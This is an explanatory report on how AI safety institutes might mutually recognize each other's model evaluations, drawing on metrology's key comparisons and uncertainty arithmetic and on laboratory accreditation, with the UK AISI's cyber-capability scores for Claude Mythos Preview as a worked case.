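# Mutual recognition in metrology and accreditation as a model for recognizing AI evaluation results

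## What would it mean to recognize another country's AI evaluation?

Under mutual recognition, bodies in different countries agree to accept each other's results, or each other's competence, without repeating the work. Trade in goods has relied on it for decades. National metrology institutes, which keep their countries' measurement standards, accept each other's calibration certificates under an arrangement that the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up in 1999. Accreditation bodies, which check whether laboratories and certifiers are competent, accept each other's accreditations under a second set of arrangements, which Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run since January 2026. AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, have no equivalent, although they are interested in the same few models.

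A case from April 2026 shows where the question comes up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic had announced on 7 April, could carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the hardest part of the test that the model finished was "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

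Reuters quoted the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on 28 April as saying that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was the only one of eight European agencies to confirm to Politico that it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but it had not been able to test the model itself. If the BSI does get access, it can build its own simulated network and test the model again, or it can accept the British result and assign its staff to other work.

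If a country gets no access to a model, the British result may be all it has. This can happen even to well-connected governments. Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 2 June 2026, but Europe lost that access the same month, according to Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey (2026). In September the White House asked US developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand access and depends on the developers' goodwill. Money is also a limit. An article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, puts AISI's annual budget at almost $90 million and its US counterpart's at only $15 million.

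### Four things a second country might accept

If the BSI adopted the British result, it could be accepting any combination of four claims.

One thing the BSI could recognize is AISI's competence: its staff know how to build such a network, run a model in it and check the logs for mistakes. Recognizing that competence does not establish that any particular result is correct, since a good laboratory can still make errors, but it gives the BSI a reason to begin by trusting AISI's next report.

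Recognition could also mean accepting that the score is right, which means that a second competent evaluator testing the same model in the same way would get the same score within the stated uncertainty. Testing in the same way includes using the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, found that performance was still climbing at that limit, and expects that a larger budget would raise it further. A German run with twice the budget could therefore produce a higher score without either institute having made an error. The model must also be the same. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI later tested it.

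The BSI might also accept AISI's judgment of the risk that the score implies. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI did not conclude that the model could attack better-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. Germany could accept every number and still assess the risk differently, for instance because it believes its hospitals are easier or harder to break into than AISI's simulated company.

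A correct score can still be misread as a measure of risk. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", imitates the control systems of an industrial plant, and Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warned that the failure was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial controls, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude that power stations were safe. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

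The last part is deciding what to do about the risk, which no foreign institute can do for another country. AISI advised British organisations to get the basics right: security updates, access controls and logging. A German government that shared AISI's view of the risk might still want to do less, or to do more, such as ordering operators of critical infrastructure to take particular precautions. That decision depends on German law, what the country has to lose and who answers to voters if things go wrong.

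The arrangements in metrology and accreditation deal mainly with competence and the score. This is enough for most products because somebody has settled the questions of risk and decision before the test begins.

### How a kettle's test report leads back to a national standard

For example, a factory might make electric kettles for export to a country whose safety standard limits the handle to 60 °C (the figures in this example are invented). The factory sends a kettle to a laboratory, which boils water in it and reads a sensor on the handle.

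Reading the sensor is *measurement*, which means finding the value of a quantity. The standard specifies where on the handle to measure the temperature, after how many boils, and at what room temperature. Without these details, one laboratory might measure near the lid after one boil and another near the base after five, and they would get different numbers without either being wrong. The quantity, specified this closely, is the *measurand*. *Testing* is the whole prescribed procedure: preparing the kettle, boiling the water, taking the measurement and reporting the result against the requirement.

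The sensor may read too high or too low, and *calibration* establishes by how much. A calibration laboratory puts the sensor in a heated bath beside a better thermometer and issues a certificate, which might state that the sensor reads 0.2 °C too high at 60 °C, with a given uncertainty. The better thermometer has a certificate from the national metrology institute. An international temperature scale assigns fixed values to certain physical events, such as 29.7646 °C to the melting of gallium, and the institute checks its thermometers against these. Anyone who doubts the factory's report can follow the certificates from the measurement of the kettle handle back to the melting point of gallium. Metrologists call such an unbroken, documented chain *traceability*, and each link in it adds to the uncertainty.

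Two further activities concern trust in people and organisations. In *certification*, a certifier examines the test report, often inspects the factory, and attests that this model of kettle meets the standard. In *accreditation*, an authoritative body examines the laboratory or the certifier and confirms that it is competent for a defined list of tasks. A laboratory's accreditation for measuring surface temperatures, for example, does not cover measuring leakage currents.

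If the importing country trusts this chain, nobody there has to test the kettle again. A standards committee, rather than anyone in the chain, judged beforehand whether 60 °C is safe, based on what it knew about burns, and the importing country's law allows a kettle that passes to be sold. Certification goes slightly further than a score because it ends in a verdict, but that verdict applies a limit set by others. Mythos Preview had no such limit to meet, because governments have not agreed how many completed attacks on The Last Ones are too many. A second country that accepts the British score therefore still has to do most of the work of deciding whether the result is acceptable.

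### What a stated uncertainty allows

Suppose that the laboratory, after correcting for its sensor's known error, finds a handle temperature of 57.0 °C. It knows of two sources of doubt. The sensor's calibration is uncertain by 0.3 °C, and repeated tests scatter by 0.4 °C, both expressed as standard deviations. If the two are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

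√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 °C

This is the *standard uncertainty*. Laboratories usually double it to get the *expanded uncertainty*, here 1.0 °C, and report 57.0 ± 1.0 °C. When the errors follow a roughly normal distribution, such a range contains the true value about 95% of the time. The kettle passes because the whole range is below the limit. At 59.5 °C, the range would have included the limit, and the laboratory would have needed a rule, agreed in advance, to decide whether the kettle passed.

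The uncertainty also makes it possible to tell whether two laboratories disagree, which the measured values alone would not show. If a second laboratory measures the same kettle at 58.2 °C, with the same standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C, its result differs from the first laboratory's 57.0 °C by 1.2 °C. The standard uncertainty of that difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 °C, and the expanded uncertainty is about 1.4 °C. Since 1.2 is smaller than 1.4, the measurements give no reason to think that the laboratories disagree.

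The same arithmetic can be applied to the AISI test. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, the standard uncertainty is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Three successes in ten give 30%, with a standard uncertainty of about 14 percentage points, and six in ten give 60%, with about 15. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are 30 points apart on The Last Ones, but the expanded uncertainty of that difference is about 42 points. The formula is crude for so few attempts, but these two counts alone almost certainly cannot show that the newer checkpoint was better. Cooling Tower, which only the newer one completed, is stronger evidence of a jump.

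If the BSI repeated the test with ten attempts and got six successes, or only one, the result would not contradict the British figure, so a repeat of the same size would be a weak check on it. The calculation also covers only the scatter between attempts, which corresponds to the 0.4 °C. AISI's published figures include nothing that corresponds to the 0.3 °C, the part of the uncertainty that comes from comparing an instrument with a known reference.

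### What the institutes have agreed so far

If AI safety institutes come to recognize each other's evaluations, the obvious place to arrange it is the body they already share, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024. The signatories speak of promoting "complementarity and interoperability in our technical methodologies", according to the text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, and list possible steps such as sharing information about models and creating evaluations together. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Germany and Italy had signed and were possible members, but that the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place. Germany therefore belongs only through the European Union, although it has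 since founded an institute, as have Brazil and Israel.

The Network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the name used in its *Mission Statement* (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They took the present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became Network Coordinator, a role it holds through 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change of name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

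Not all members describe the purpose the same way. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI is part of NIST, the US national metrology institute, which already takes part in the older model of mutual recognition in metrology.

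The members' publications so far concern shared practice. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some general principles they agreed on in February 2026. Under these principles, evaluators should state their objectives in advance, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and report uncertainty. By July the Network had run three joint testing exercises and finished its first best-practice document. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the latest exercise. Agreement on measurement science should "enhance comparability between evaluations", according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

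Comparability is a more modest aim than recognition, because two governments can have perfectly comparable results and still each insist on running its own test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gives advice to third-party evaluators and does not oblige governments to accept anything. It also excludes the interpretation of results and tests of AI agents (systems that act through tools over many steps), and AISI's simulated attacks are agent tests. No member commits in any of these publications to accept another's score, or to treat another institute as competent without checking. No recognition arrangement had been announced by mid-November 2026.

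Developers have some reason to want mutual recognition of AI evaluations. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping national evaluation regimes. The nearest thing to a step toward recognition is an October 2026 agreement between Britain and Canada to work on standards that would "enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). That recognition would apply to practices. On testing itself, the two governments promised only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities". Costa Rica has proposed going further by building "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification", starting with shared terminology and consistent documentation, according to a United Nations transcript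 of a 2026 meeting on AI.

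## How do national metrology institutes come to accept each other's measurements?

National metrology institutes took about sixteen years to get from a recognized problem to a signed mutual recognition arrangement (MRA). In the early 1980s, many US regulators accepted a measuring instrument only if NIST, the US institute, had calibrated it. Manufacturers elsewhere had to send their instruments to the United States, even if their own country's institute could have calibrated them just as well. Henson (2015), in *The CIPM MRA*, recalls that this cost manufacturers time and money, and that NIST did not welcome the extra work either. Henson was then a director at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the intergovernmental organisation near Paris that coordinates measurement standards worldwide.

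The metrology institutes of the larger trading nations dealt with the problem by signing bilateral agreements with NIST, often after comparing standards with it. NIST then explained to US regulators why they could accept the foreign calibrations, though a regulator could still refuse. The CIPM noticed the trend in 1983 but was reluctant to intervene in what it regarded as a matter between pairs of sovereign states. It could also see that bilateral agreements would be hard to extend to every country. The 38 countries that eventually signed a multilateral agreement would have needed 703 bilateral ones (38 × 37 / 2) to cover every pair, and small countries had too little trade to be a priority.

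Another reason to act came from accreditation bodies, which wanted a database showing which national institutes' claims were justified. They were checking growing numbers of commercial calibration laboratories, and these relied on the institutes for their own calibrations. Meanwhile, the institutes had formed regional organisations in the Asia-Pacific in 1980, Europe in 1987 and the Americas in 1988, and these had begun to run their own comparisons. But if a laboratory's measurements agreed with those of its neighbours in Asia, that did not show they would also agree with a European laboratory's.

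Serious drafting of the mutual recognition arrangement began after a 1995 resolution. The institutes' directors reviewed a draft line by line in February 1997 and discussed the text in detail again in 1998. Many institutes were not used to letting foreign colleagues review their capabilities, and some had no formal quality system (documented procedures for keeping their work reliable). The directors of institutes from 38 countries signed the arrangement on 14 October 1999, together with two international organisations.

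### What the signatories recognize

In metrology, a "standard" is usually a physical reference, such as a weight or a sealed cell of pure water, rather than a document. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) is an arrangement with two parts. In the first, the institutes recognize the *degree of equivalence* of each other's national standards, a measure of how closely a standard agrees with a reference value. In the second, they recognize each other's calibration and measurement certificates as valid for the quantities and ranges that each institute has listed in a public database. An institute may join the first part alone.

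The second part takes more trust. Even if Korea's institute has an excellent temperature standard, it could send a customer's thermometer back with a wrong certificate because the bath was unevenly heated or a technician miscopied a figure. The institutes therefore want evidence about each other's everyday work as well as their standards. The process starts with measurements, and quality systems and peer review then provide this evidence.

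### How a key comparison runs

The CIPM's specialist committees for fields such as mass and thermometry choose the key comparisons. They cannot test every service an institute offers, so they pick measurements that use the field's main techniques. One participant, the pilot institute, organises each comparison and writes its protocol.

The institutes first need a travelling standard to measure, such as a weight, a lamp or a microphone, that can survive transport without changing. One standard may go round all the participants in turn, or the pilot institute may send a separate one to each. Under BIPM's guideline *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (CIPM MRA-G-11, 2021), the circulation should take no more than eighteen months except in unusual circumstances, and some standards have to be carried by hand rather than sent by courier. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in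 Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes how the pilot institute measures the standard again during the circulation. Without these checks, a drift in the standard could look like a disagreement between the institutes.

The protocol fixes what the participants measure and how they handle the object. It does not have to prescribe how each institute realizes its own standard, since the comparison tests whether the standards agree as they are. The kilogram, for example, is now defined by the Planck constant, a constant of nature, and institutes realize it in very different ways. Some use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and others determine the number of atoms in a silicon sphere. Methods this different are unlikely to share the same error, so their agreement is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between two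 copies of the same apparatus.

Each institute has six weeks from the end of its measurement period to report a value and an uncertainty budget, which lists the sources of doubt and how much each contributes. The pilot leaves any value without a budget out of the draft report. In a comparison of phase noise (small irregularities in the timing of an electronic signal) that Salzenstein and others reported in 2006, three European laboratories gave no uncertainties. Their values looked similar to most of the others, but without uncertainties nobody could tell whether they agreed.

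### Where the reference value comes from

The pilot normally calculates the reference value from the participants' own results, often as an average that gives more weight to results with smaller uncertainties. The specialist committee has to approve the method. CIPM describes the reference value as normally close to the true value in international units, but accepts that an individual participant's result may be closer. For some chemical measurements, the link to international units is difficult to make. In exceptional cases, a committee may decide that no reference value is appropriate and compare the institutes' results only in pairs.

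Statisticians disagree with the guideline's expectation that the protocol propose a method for calculating the reference value before anyone has measured anything. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, explains that a task group wanted to change this because the right statistical model depends on the data, and the results sometimes scatter more than the stated uncertainties can explain, which the group calls "dark uncertainty". It proposed that participants agree beforehand on how they will choose a method, then choose it once the results are in. The committee for chemistry already had a working group doing this. The advance agreement matters because participants who can see the results might otherwise prefer whichever average is closest to their own results.

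### Do two results agree?

Once there is a reference value, each institute's deviation from it is simple to calculate:

*d* = *x*(lab) − *x*(ref)

The degree of equivalence consists of this deviation and its expanded uncertainty, *U*(*d*), at a 95% level of confidence. If the laboratory's result and the reference value are independent, their expanded uncertainties combine in the same way as the kettle laboratory's two sources of doubt, and dividing the deviation by the combined uncertainty gives a score that metrologists call *E_n*:

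*E_n* = *d* / √(*U*(lab)² + *U*(ref)²)

An absolute value of at most 1 counts as agreement. For example, suppose the reference value is 10.00 ± 0.03 in some unit and three laboratories report the results below (all figures are invented).

| Laboratory | Reported result | *d* | *U*(*d*) | *E_n* | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.02 ± 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | Yes |
| B | 10.10 ± 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 | No |
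| C | 10.10 ± 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.8 | Yes |

B and C measured the same value, but only B fails, because it wrongly claimed to know the answer to within 0.04. C claimed only to be within 0.12, which was correct. The comparison therefore tests the claimed uncertainty as much as the value. B could have passed with the same measurement if it had claimed an uncertainty of about 0.10.

This rewards caution up to a point. A laboratory that claimed an uncertainty of 5 units could hardly fail, but it would have to publish that figure, and customers who needed a good calibration would go elsewhere. A low *E_n* is therefore a sign that a laboratory has stated its uncertainty honestly, but anyone who wants precision also has to look at how large that uncertainty is.

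A and B also disagree with each other. As with the two kettle measurements, we can compare their difference (0.08) with its expanded uncertainty (about 0.06), and the difference is larger. The reference value cancels out of this calculation, so committees can compare institutes in pairs even when they have no reference value.

A threshold at the 95% level will also flag some laboratories that did nothing wrong. If a sound laboratory measures a lamp at 40 wavelengths, about two of its results should fall outside the limit by chance. The photometry comparison guidelines that BIPM publishes therefore allow up to one point in twenty to lie outside the limit if chance can explain it, for instance because the stray points form no pattern across the spectrum.

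The formula assumes that the laboratory's result and the reference value are independent, which they are not if the result went into the average. The result then pulls the reference value toward itself, and the laboratory looks closer to it than it should. For an average that weights each result by the inverse square of its uncertainty, the correct uncertainty of the difference has a minus sign, √(*U*(lab)² − *U*(ref)²). If A had contributed to the reference value in this way, its *U*(*d*) would shrink from 0.05 to about 0.026 and its score would rise from 0.4 to about 0.8, so A would still agree, but by a much smaller margin. Possolo suggests recalculating the reference value without each laboratory in turn to check how much it depends on any one of them.

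### When an institute may change its result

An institute that could see the other results before settling its own could move toward them, and the comparison would then prove nothing. Under BIPM's guideline, if the pilot institute notices a result that looks anomalous, it asks the institute that submitted it to check for numerical errors, but does not reveal the size or sign of the anomaly. That institute then knows that something looks odd, but not which way to adjust. If it finds no error, it has to let its result stand.

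The pilot then circulates a confidential first draft, Draft A, that shows participants everyone's results by name. From this point they may correct reporting mistakes, such as a typing error, a wrong unit prefix or a figure copied wrongly into the draft. They may not withdraw a result just because it disagrees with the reference value or with what they have told their customers. They may remove a value or abandon the comparison only if the cause is unrelated to the laboratory's performance, such as a travelling standard that drifted or broke, and only with clear evidence of the failure and every participant's consent.

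An institute that still believes its result was unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant. The new comparison is separate, and the first result stands. If the participants and the committees cannot settle a disagreement about the results, the CIPM decides.

Once all the participants agree on Draft A, it becomes Draft B and goes to the specialist committee. The approved version becomes the public final report, and BIPM enters the results in its key comparison database. The reports used to appear in a supplement to the journal *Metrologia*, but BIPM has published them on its own website since the end of 2025, according to its *CIPM MRA Comparison reports*.

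### Linking a regional comparison to a global one

One object cannot visit every institute in the world, so when an object travels from one participant to the next, the guideline typically limits a global comparison to three institutes from each region. The regional organisations then run comparisons for their other members, usually with a different object. At least one institute has to take part in both the global and the regional comparison, and the guideline recommends two or more.

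The shared participants make it possible to carry the global reference value across. Suppose that a linking institute measured 0.02 above the reference value in the global comparison. In the regional one it measures the new object at 20.05, while a laboratory that did not take part globally gets 20.08. The laboratory is 0.03 above the linking institute, which is itself 0.02 above the reference value, so the laboratory's deviation is 0.05:

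*d*(lab) = *x*(lab) − *x*(link) + *d*(link)

Linking a regional comparison to a global one works only if the linking institute's error has stayed the same between the two. If its equipment has drifted, the resulting error carries over into the results of every laboratory in the region. Such drift is easier to spot with several linking institutes, and CIPM notes that the uncertainty of the link depends on their number and the quality of their results. The regional comparison does not change the global reference value, and a degree of equivalence obtained through a link has the same status as any other.

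A linked comparison can involve just two institutes. In November 2026, BIPM published one between the institutes of Italy and Portugal on calibrating hydrometers, the floating instruments that measure a liquid's density. It is linked to an earlier global comparison in the same field.

### From a comparison to a published claim

Customers buy calibrations, and the database lists what an institute offers them as calibration and measurement capabilities (CMCs). A CMC states a quantity, a range and an uncertainty, for example that an institute can calibrate thermometers between 0 °C and 100 °C with an expanded uncertainty of 0.01 °C. It has to describe the service that customers ordinarily get, so an institute cannot publish the best result it has ever achieved.

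Comparisons are the main evidence for a calibration and measurement capability (CMC) claim. There are far more CMCs than comparisons, but one comparison can support several CMCs, and its protocol has to state which ones. Metrologists call this range "how far the light shines". A good result for one kind of thermometer at one temperature may also be evidence for nearby temperatures and similar instruments, but the committee has to judge how strong that evidence is.

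BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) describes how the claim is then reviewed twice. Specialists in the institute's own regional organisation examine it first. If they approve it, specialists from other regions examine it again, which makes it harder for neighbours to approve each other's claims without proper scrutiny. BIPM publishes the CMC once all the reviewing regions have agreed. A region cannot hold up a claim simply by ignoring it. Under the procedure Henson described in 2015, a region lost the right to review a claim if it did not announce within three weeks that it intended to do so.

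The institute also needs a quality system that covers all its CMCs and meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Its regional organisation checks this, either on its own or with the help of an accreditation body, and may send colleagues from other institutes to inspect the laboratory. A full review must take place at least every five years and includes evidence that the published CMCs are still valid. A comparison alone could not give this assurance, because an institute may assign its best staff to the comparison and other staff to routine work for customers.

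The institutes started before all this was complete. Until the end of 2003, or 2005 in chemistry, the arrangement ran in a transitional mode, and institutes could support their claims with older comparisons that did not meet every requirement. By May 2004, the institutes had published more than 17,000 CMCs, and about a fifth of the 470 key comparisons in the database predated the signing.

### What happens when an institute disagrees

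A poor result has consequences if it contradicts a published CMC. In the invented example, B may have been telling its customers that it can measure to within 0.04. CIPM gives an institute that cannot resolve the deviation two options: withdraw the service from the database or publish a larger uncertainty. If B chose the second option, its published uncertainty could resemble C's.

The guideline gives the regional organisation ninety days after the discrepancy is detected to present a plan for correcting it. If the plan has not solved the problem within six months of detection, the regional organisation must request the CMC's suspension. Metrologists call this "greying out", although the entry is hidden from outside users until the institute has shown that it fixed the problem. These deadlines address an earlier weakness. Henson reports that some suspended CMCs had stayed in the database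 for long periods before there was a formal procedure to reinstate or delete them.

At the top level, disagreements can be extremely small. One comparison, labelled 2021, covered cells that hold water at its triple point, 0.01 °C, where ice, liquid and vapour exist together. The thermometry committee approved the final report in 2023. According to Salzenstein and colleagues, 19 institutes took part, and the largest difference between any two travelling cells was 92 millionths of a degree. The cells' standard deviation was 26 millionths, an improvement of almost a factor of two on the previous comparison. The kettle laboratory's uncertainty of 1.0 °C is more than ten thousand times the largest difference, so these differences would not change whether a kettle passes or fails.

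Repeating a comparison can help show whether a small offset is real. In the first kilogram comparison, from 2019, the reference value lay 0.0188 milligrams below the kilogram that BIPM maintained with its working standards, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0075 milligrams. The offset was about two and a half times its standard uncertainty, large enough to suspect that it was real but not to be certain. A second comparison in 2021 and 2022 put the offset at 0.0152 milligrams, with almost the same uncertainty. The two estimates differ by only 0.0036 milligrams, which makes it less likely that the 2019 result was due to chance.

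Institutes' results do not always agree. In a key comparison of natural gas mixtures, whose final report appeared in 2022, some of the 14 institutes had one or a few discrepant results. The pilot calculated the reference values from the largest group of mutually consistent results, so the outliers did not distort them. Salzenstein and colleagues judge that the institutes' standards were comparable overall, but they do not trace whether the discrepancies affected any institute's CMCs. This case therefore does not show how often institutes receive the penalty that the rules describe.

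There is better evidence that a disagreement can lead laboratories to improve. In 2013 the European organisation ran a pilot study, a kind of trial comparison, on instruments that measure electrically charged particles in air. Some laboratories deviated from the reference value by more than their claimed uncertainty, as B did. The participants rechecked their uncertainty budgets and found sources of error they had missed, such as electronic noise and the rate at which air flowed through the instrument. In key comparisons in 2017 and 2024, many institutes were more accurate and claimed more realistic uncertainties. The improvement took over a decade. A pilot study is also not normally enough to support a CMC, so the laboratories could learn from the first round without risking a published claim.

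### What the signatories are not obliged to do

Directors of the institutes signed the arrangement with the approval of their national authorities, but it is not a treaty. CIPM states that it creates no binding rights, liabilities or obligations in national or international law. An institute can leave with six months' notice. Each institute remains solely responsible for its own measurements, so if a Korean certificate is wrong, the German institute that recognized it does not share responsibility for the error.

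Signing the arrangement commits an institute and any others it represents, but not necessarily other agencies in its country. The US regulators who insisted on NIST calibrations in the 1980s could legally have kept doing so after 1999, even though NIST itself now recognized the foreign certificates. The arrangement was meant to give governments a technical foundation for wider agreements on trade and regulation, which they would have to make themselves.

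The arrangement has nevertheless made a practical difference where someone with authority chose to rely on it. Henson describes a Korean manufacturer that built two offshore platforms for an oil consortium in Russia. Some 10,000 instruments on board had to be traceable to Russian national standards, the sort of problem that had led to the arrangement. Russia's metrology institute cited both countries' participation to justify calibrating the instruments in Korea, which saved 16 million US dollars. A similar project for an oil company operating in the United States saved 11 million. These figures come from the Korean metrology institute, which has an interest in showing that its work is worth the money, and they don't cover projects where the customer or regulator refused to rely on the arrangement.

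### The cost of checking everyone

The institutes' directors had expected a lot of work at the beginning, but according to Henson they had not expected it to continue. It did, because more countries joined, existing members added services, new fields such as chemistry needed their own comparisons, and old comparisons had to be repeated. Much of the work fell to a few leading institutes, whose staff organised the comparisons and reviewed everybody else's claims. Germany, for example, had taken part in 798 of the 1,767 comparisons registered by April 2022, or 45%, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement* by AIST, the research organisation that includes Japan's national metrology institute.

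A later review, CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), counted almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 CMCs. The working group called the arrangement a great success but wanted the total effort to stop growing and, where possible, to fall. It made nine main recommendations. Global comparisons with a circulating object should typically include no more than three institutes per region, and committees should interpret each result as widely as reasonable so that it could support more claims. Institutes should publish fewer, broader CMCs and stop treating the number of entries as a measure of success. The group also recommended a better database and a risk-based review, with less checking where an incorrect claim would do little harm to the arrangement.

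Several of these changes are now in the rules. The limit of three institutes is in the 2021 guideline, the ban on artificially splitting up CMCs is in the current overview, and reviewers now work through the database's own website. Lighter review was harder to agree on. The chemistry committee had already decided in April 2016 to keep checking claims between regions as before, because not every region had enough experts to check them alone. Checking twice takes more work, but a region that is short of experts may have to rely on the second check.

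The growth has continued more slowly. In November 2026 BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* listed 262 participants, 1,290 key comparisons, 786 supplementary comparisons (which cover needs that the key comparisons do not) and 26,448 CMCs. The number of CMCs has risen by roughly 10% since the 2016 review. Based on these figures and AIST's yearly totals, institutes appear to have registered about 80 comparisons a year between 2011 and 2016 and about 63 a year since then. The CMC count is a poor measure of work, however, because institutes can replace many entries with a single table or formula.

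Reviewers are still busy. In chemistry and biology, the regions submitted 311 new or revised CMC claims for the 2026 review. According to a BIPM update, some institutes in these fields have replaced several CMCs with a few broader ones, while many others keep submitting more. In thermometry, a 2026 meeting agenda on BIPM's website includes "difficulties and delays" in the review of CMCs over the previous two years.

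## How does accreditation make a foreign test report acceptable?

National metrology institutes can check each other because there are only a few hundred of them. The accreditation system, by contrast, covers more than 70,000 calibration and test laboratories, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. A Hong Kong importer of kettles cannot visit the laboratory behind every test report it receives, but it can ask whether an accreditation body has visited it and whether anyone has checked that body.

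Suppose the kettle factory from the earlier example is in Lithuania and wants to sell its kettles in Hong Kong. Its laboratory first has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, as the national metrology institutes do. The standard covers what could make a reading of 57.0 °C wrong, such as untrained staff, an uncalibrated sensor, an unsuitable method or pressure from the customer. It also requires the laboratory to evaluate its measurement uncertainty.

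Lithuania's accreditation body, LA, sends assessors to check all this. They read the laboratory's procedures and past reports, interview the staff and watch a technician test a kettle. If they find problems, the laboratory has to deal with them before LA grants accreditation. LA then has to return at least every two years. LA's duties come from ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, which also requires someone other than the assessors to decide whether to grant accreditation.

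Hong Kong's accreditation body, HKAS, still needs a reason to trust LA. It gets one from *peer evaluation*, in which staff of accreditation bodies in other countries inspect LA, normally through a regional group. If LA passes, it can sign an international arrangement that HKAS has also signed. HKAS's *FAQ / Information* explains that its partners treat the reports it endorses as technically as valid as those they endorse themselves. HKAS owes its partners the same treatment, so it regards the Lithuanian report much as it would one from an accredited laboratory in Hong Kong.

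Only accreditation bodies make this commitment, so HKAS's signature does not bind the authority that decides which kettles Hong Kong's shops may sell, although *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

### What the accreditation covers

LA accredits the laboratory for a list of tests, called its *scope of accreditation*. Each entry typically names a kind of product, the property to be measured and the method. For the kettle, the relevant entry might be "surface temperature of household appliances", followed by the number of a test standard. The importer should look for that entry rather than for LA's logo on the laboratory's website.

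Accreditation bodies are also recognised only for specific activities. LA's signature sheet from May 2026, Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026), lists seven, each with a standard and a date. Recognition for testing dates from January 2018, and recognition for product certification from July 2019. The sheet does not list proficiency test organisers, so if LA accredited one, the other signatories would have no duty under the arrangement to treat that accreditation as equivalent to their own.

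### What proficiency tests add

Watching a technician follow the right procedure doesn't tell an assessor whether the resulting number is correct. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are therefore expected to compare their results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists, usually through a proficiency test. A provider sends the same item, or nearly identical items, to many laboratories and compares their answers with an assigned value. ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for these providers, requires them to check that the items are alike and stable, and to take precautions against laboratories copying each other's answers.

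Many providers report a *z*-score:

*z* = (*x*(lab) − *x*(assigned)) / *σ*

Here *σ* is a standard deviation that the provider sets for the exercise, often based on how accurate the results need to be for their purpose. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or above or −3 or below requires action. Suppose the assigned temperature of a heated plate is 57.0 °C and *σ* is 0.8 °C. A laboratory that reports 58.2 °C scores 1.5 and passes. One that reports 59.8 °C scores 3.5 and has to find out what went wrong.

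Because the provider chooses *σ*, a laboratory cannot pass a proficiency test by claiming a very large uncertainty, as it could with the *E_n* score from key comparisons. But laboratories usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and may take more care with the test item than with a customer's product.

### What the peer evaluators examine

Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the international arrangements. Their latest joint rules for peer evaluation, IAF/ILAC (2025), become mandatory in March 2027. Each accreditation body undergoes a full evaluation every four years. It sends the evaluation team its documents, including a self-assessment, three months before the visit, which should preferably take no more than a week.

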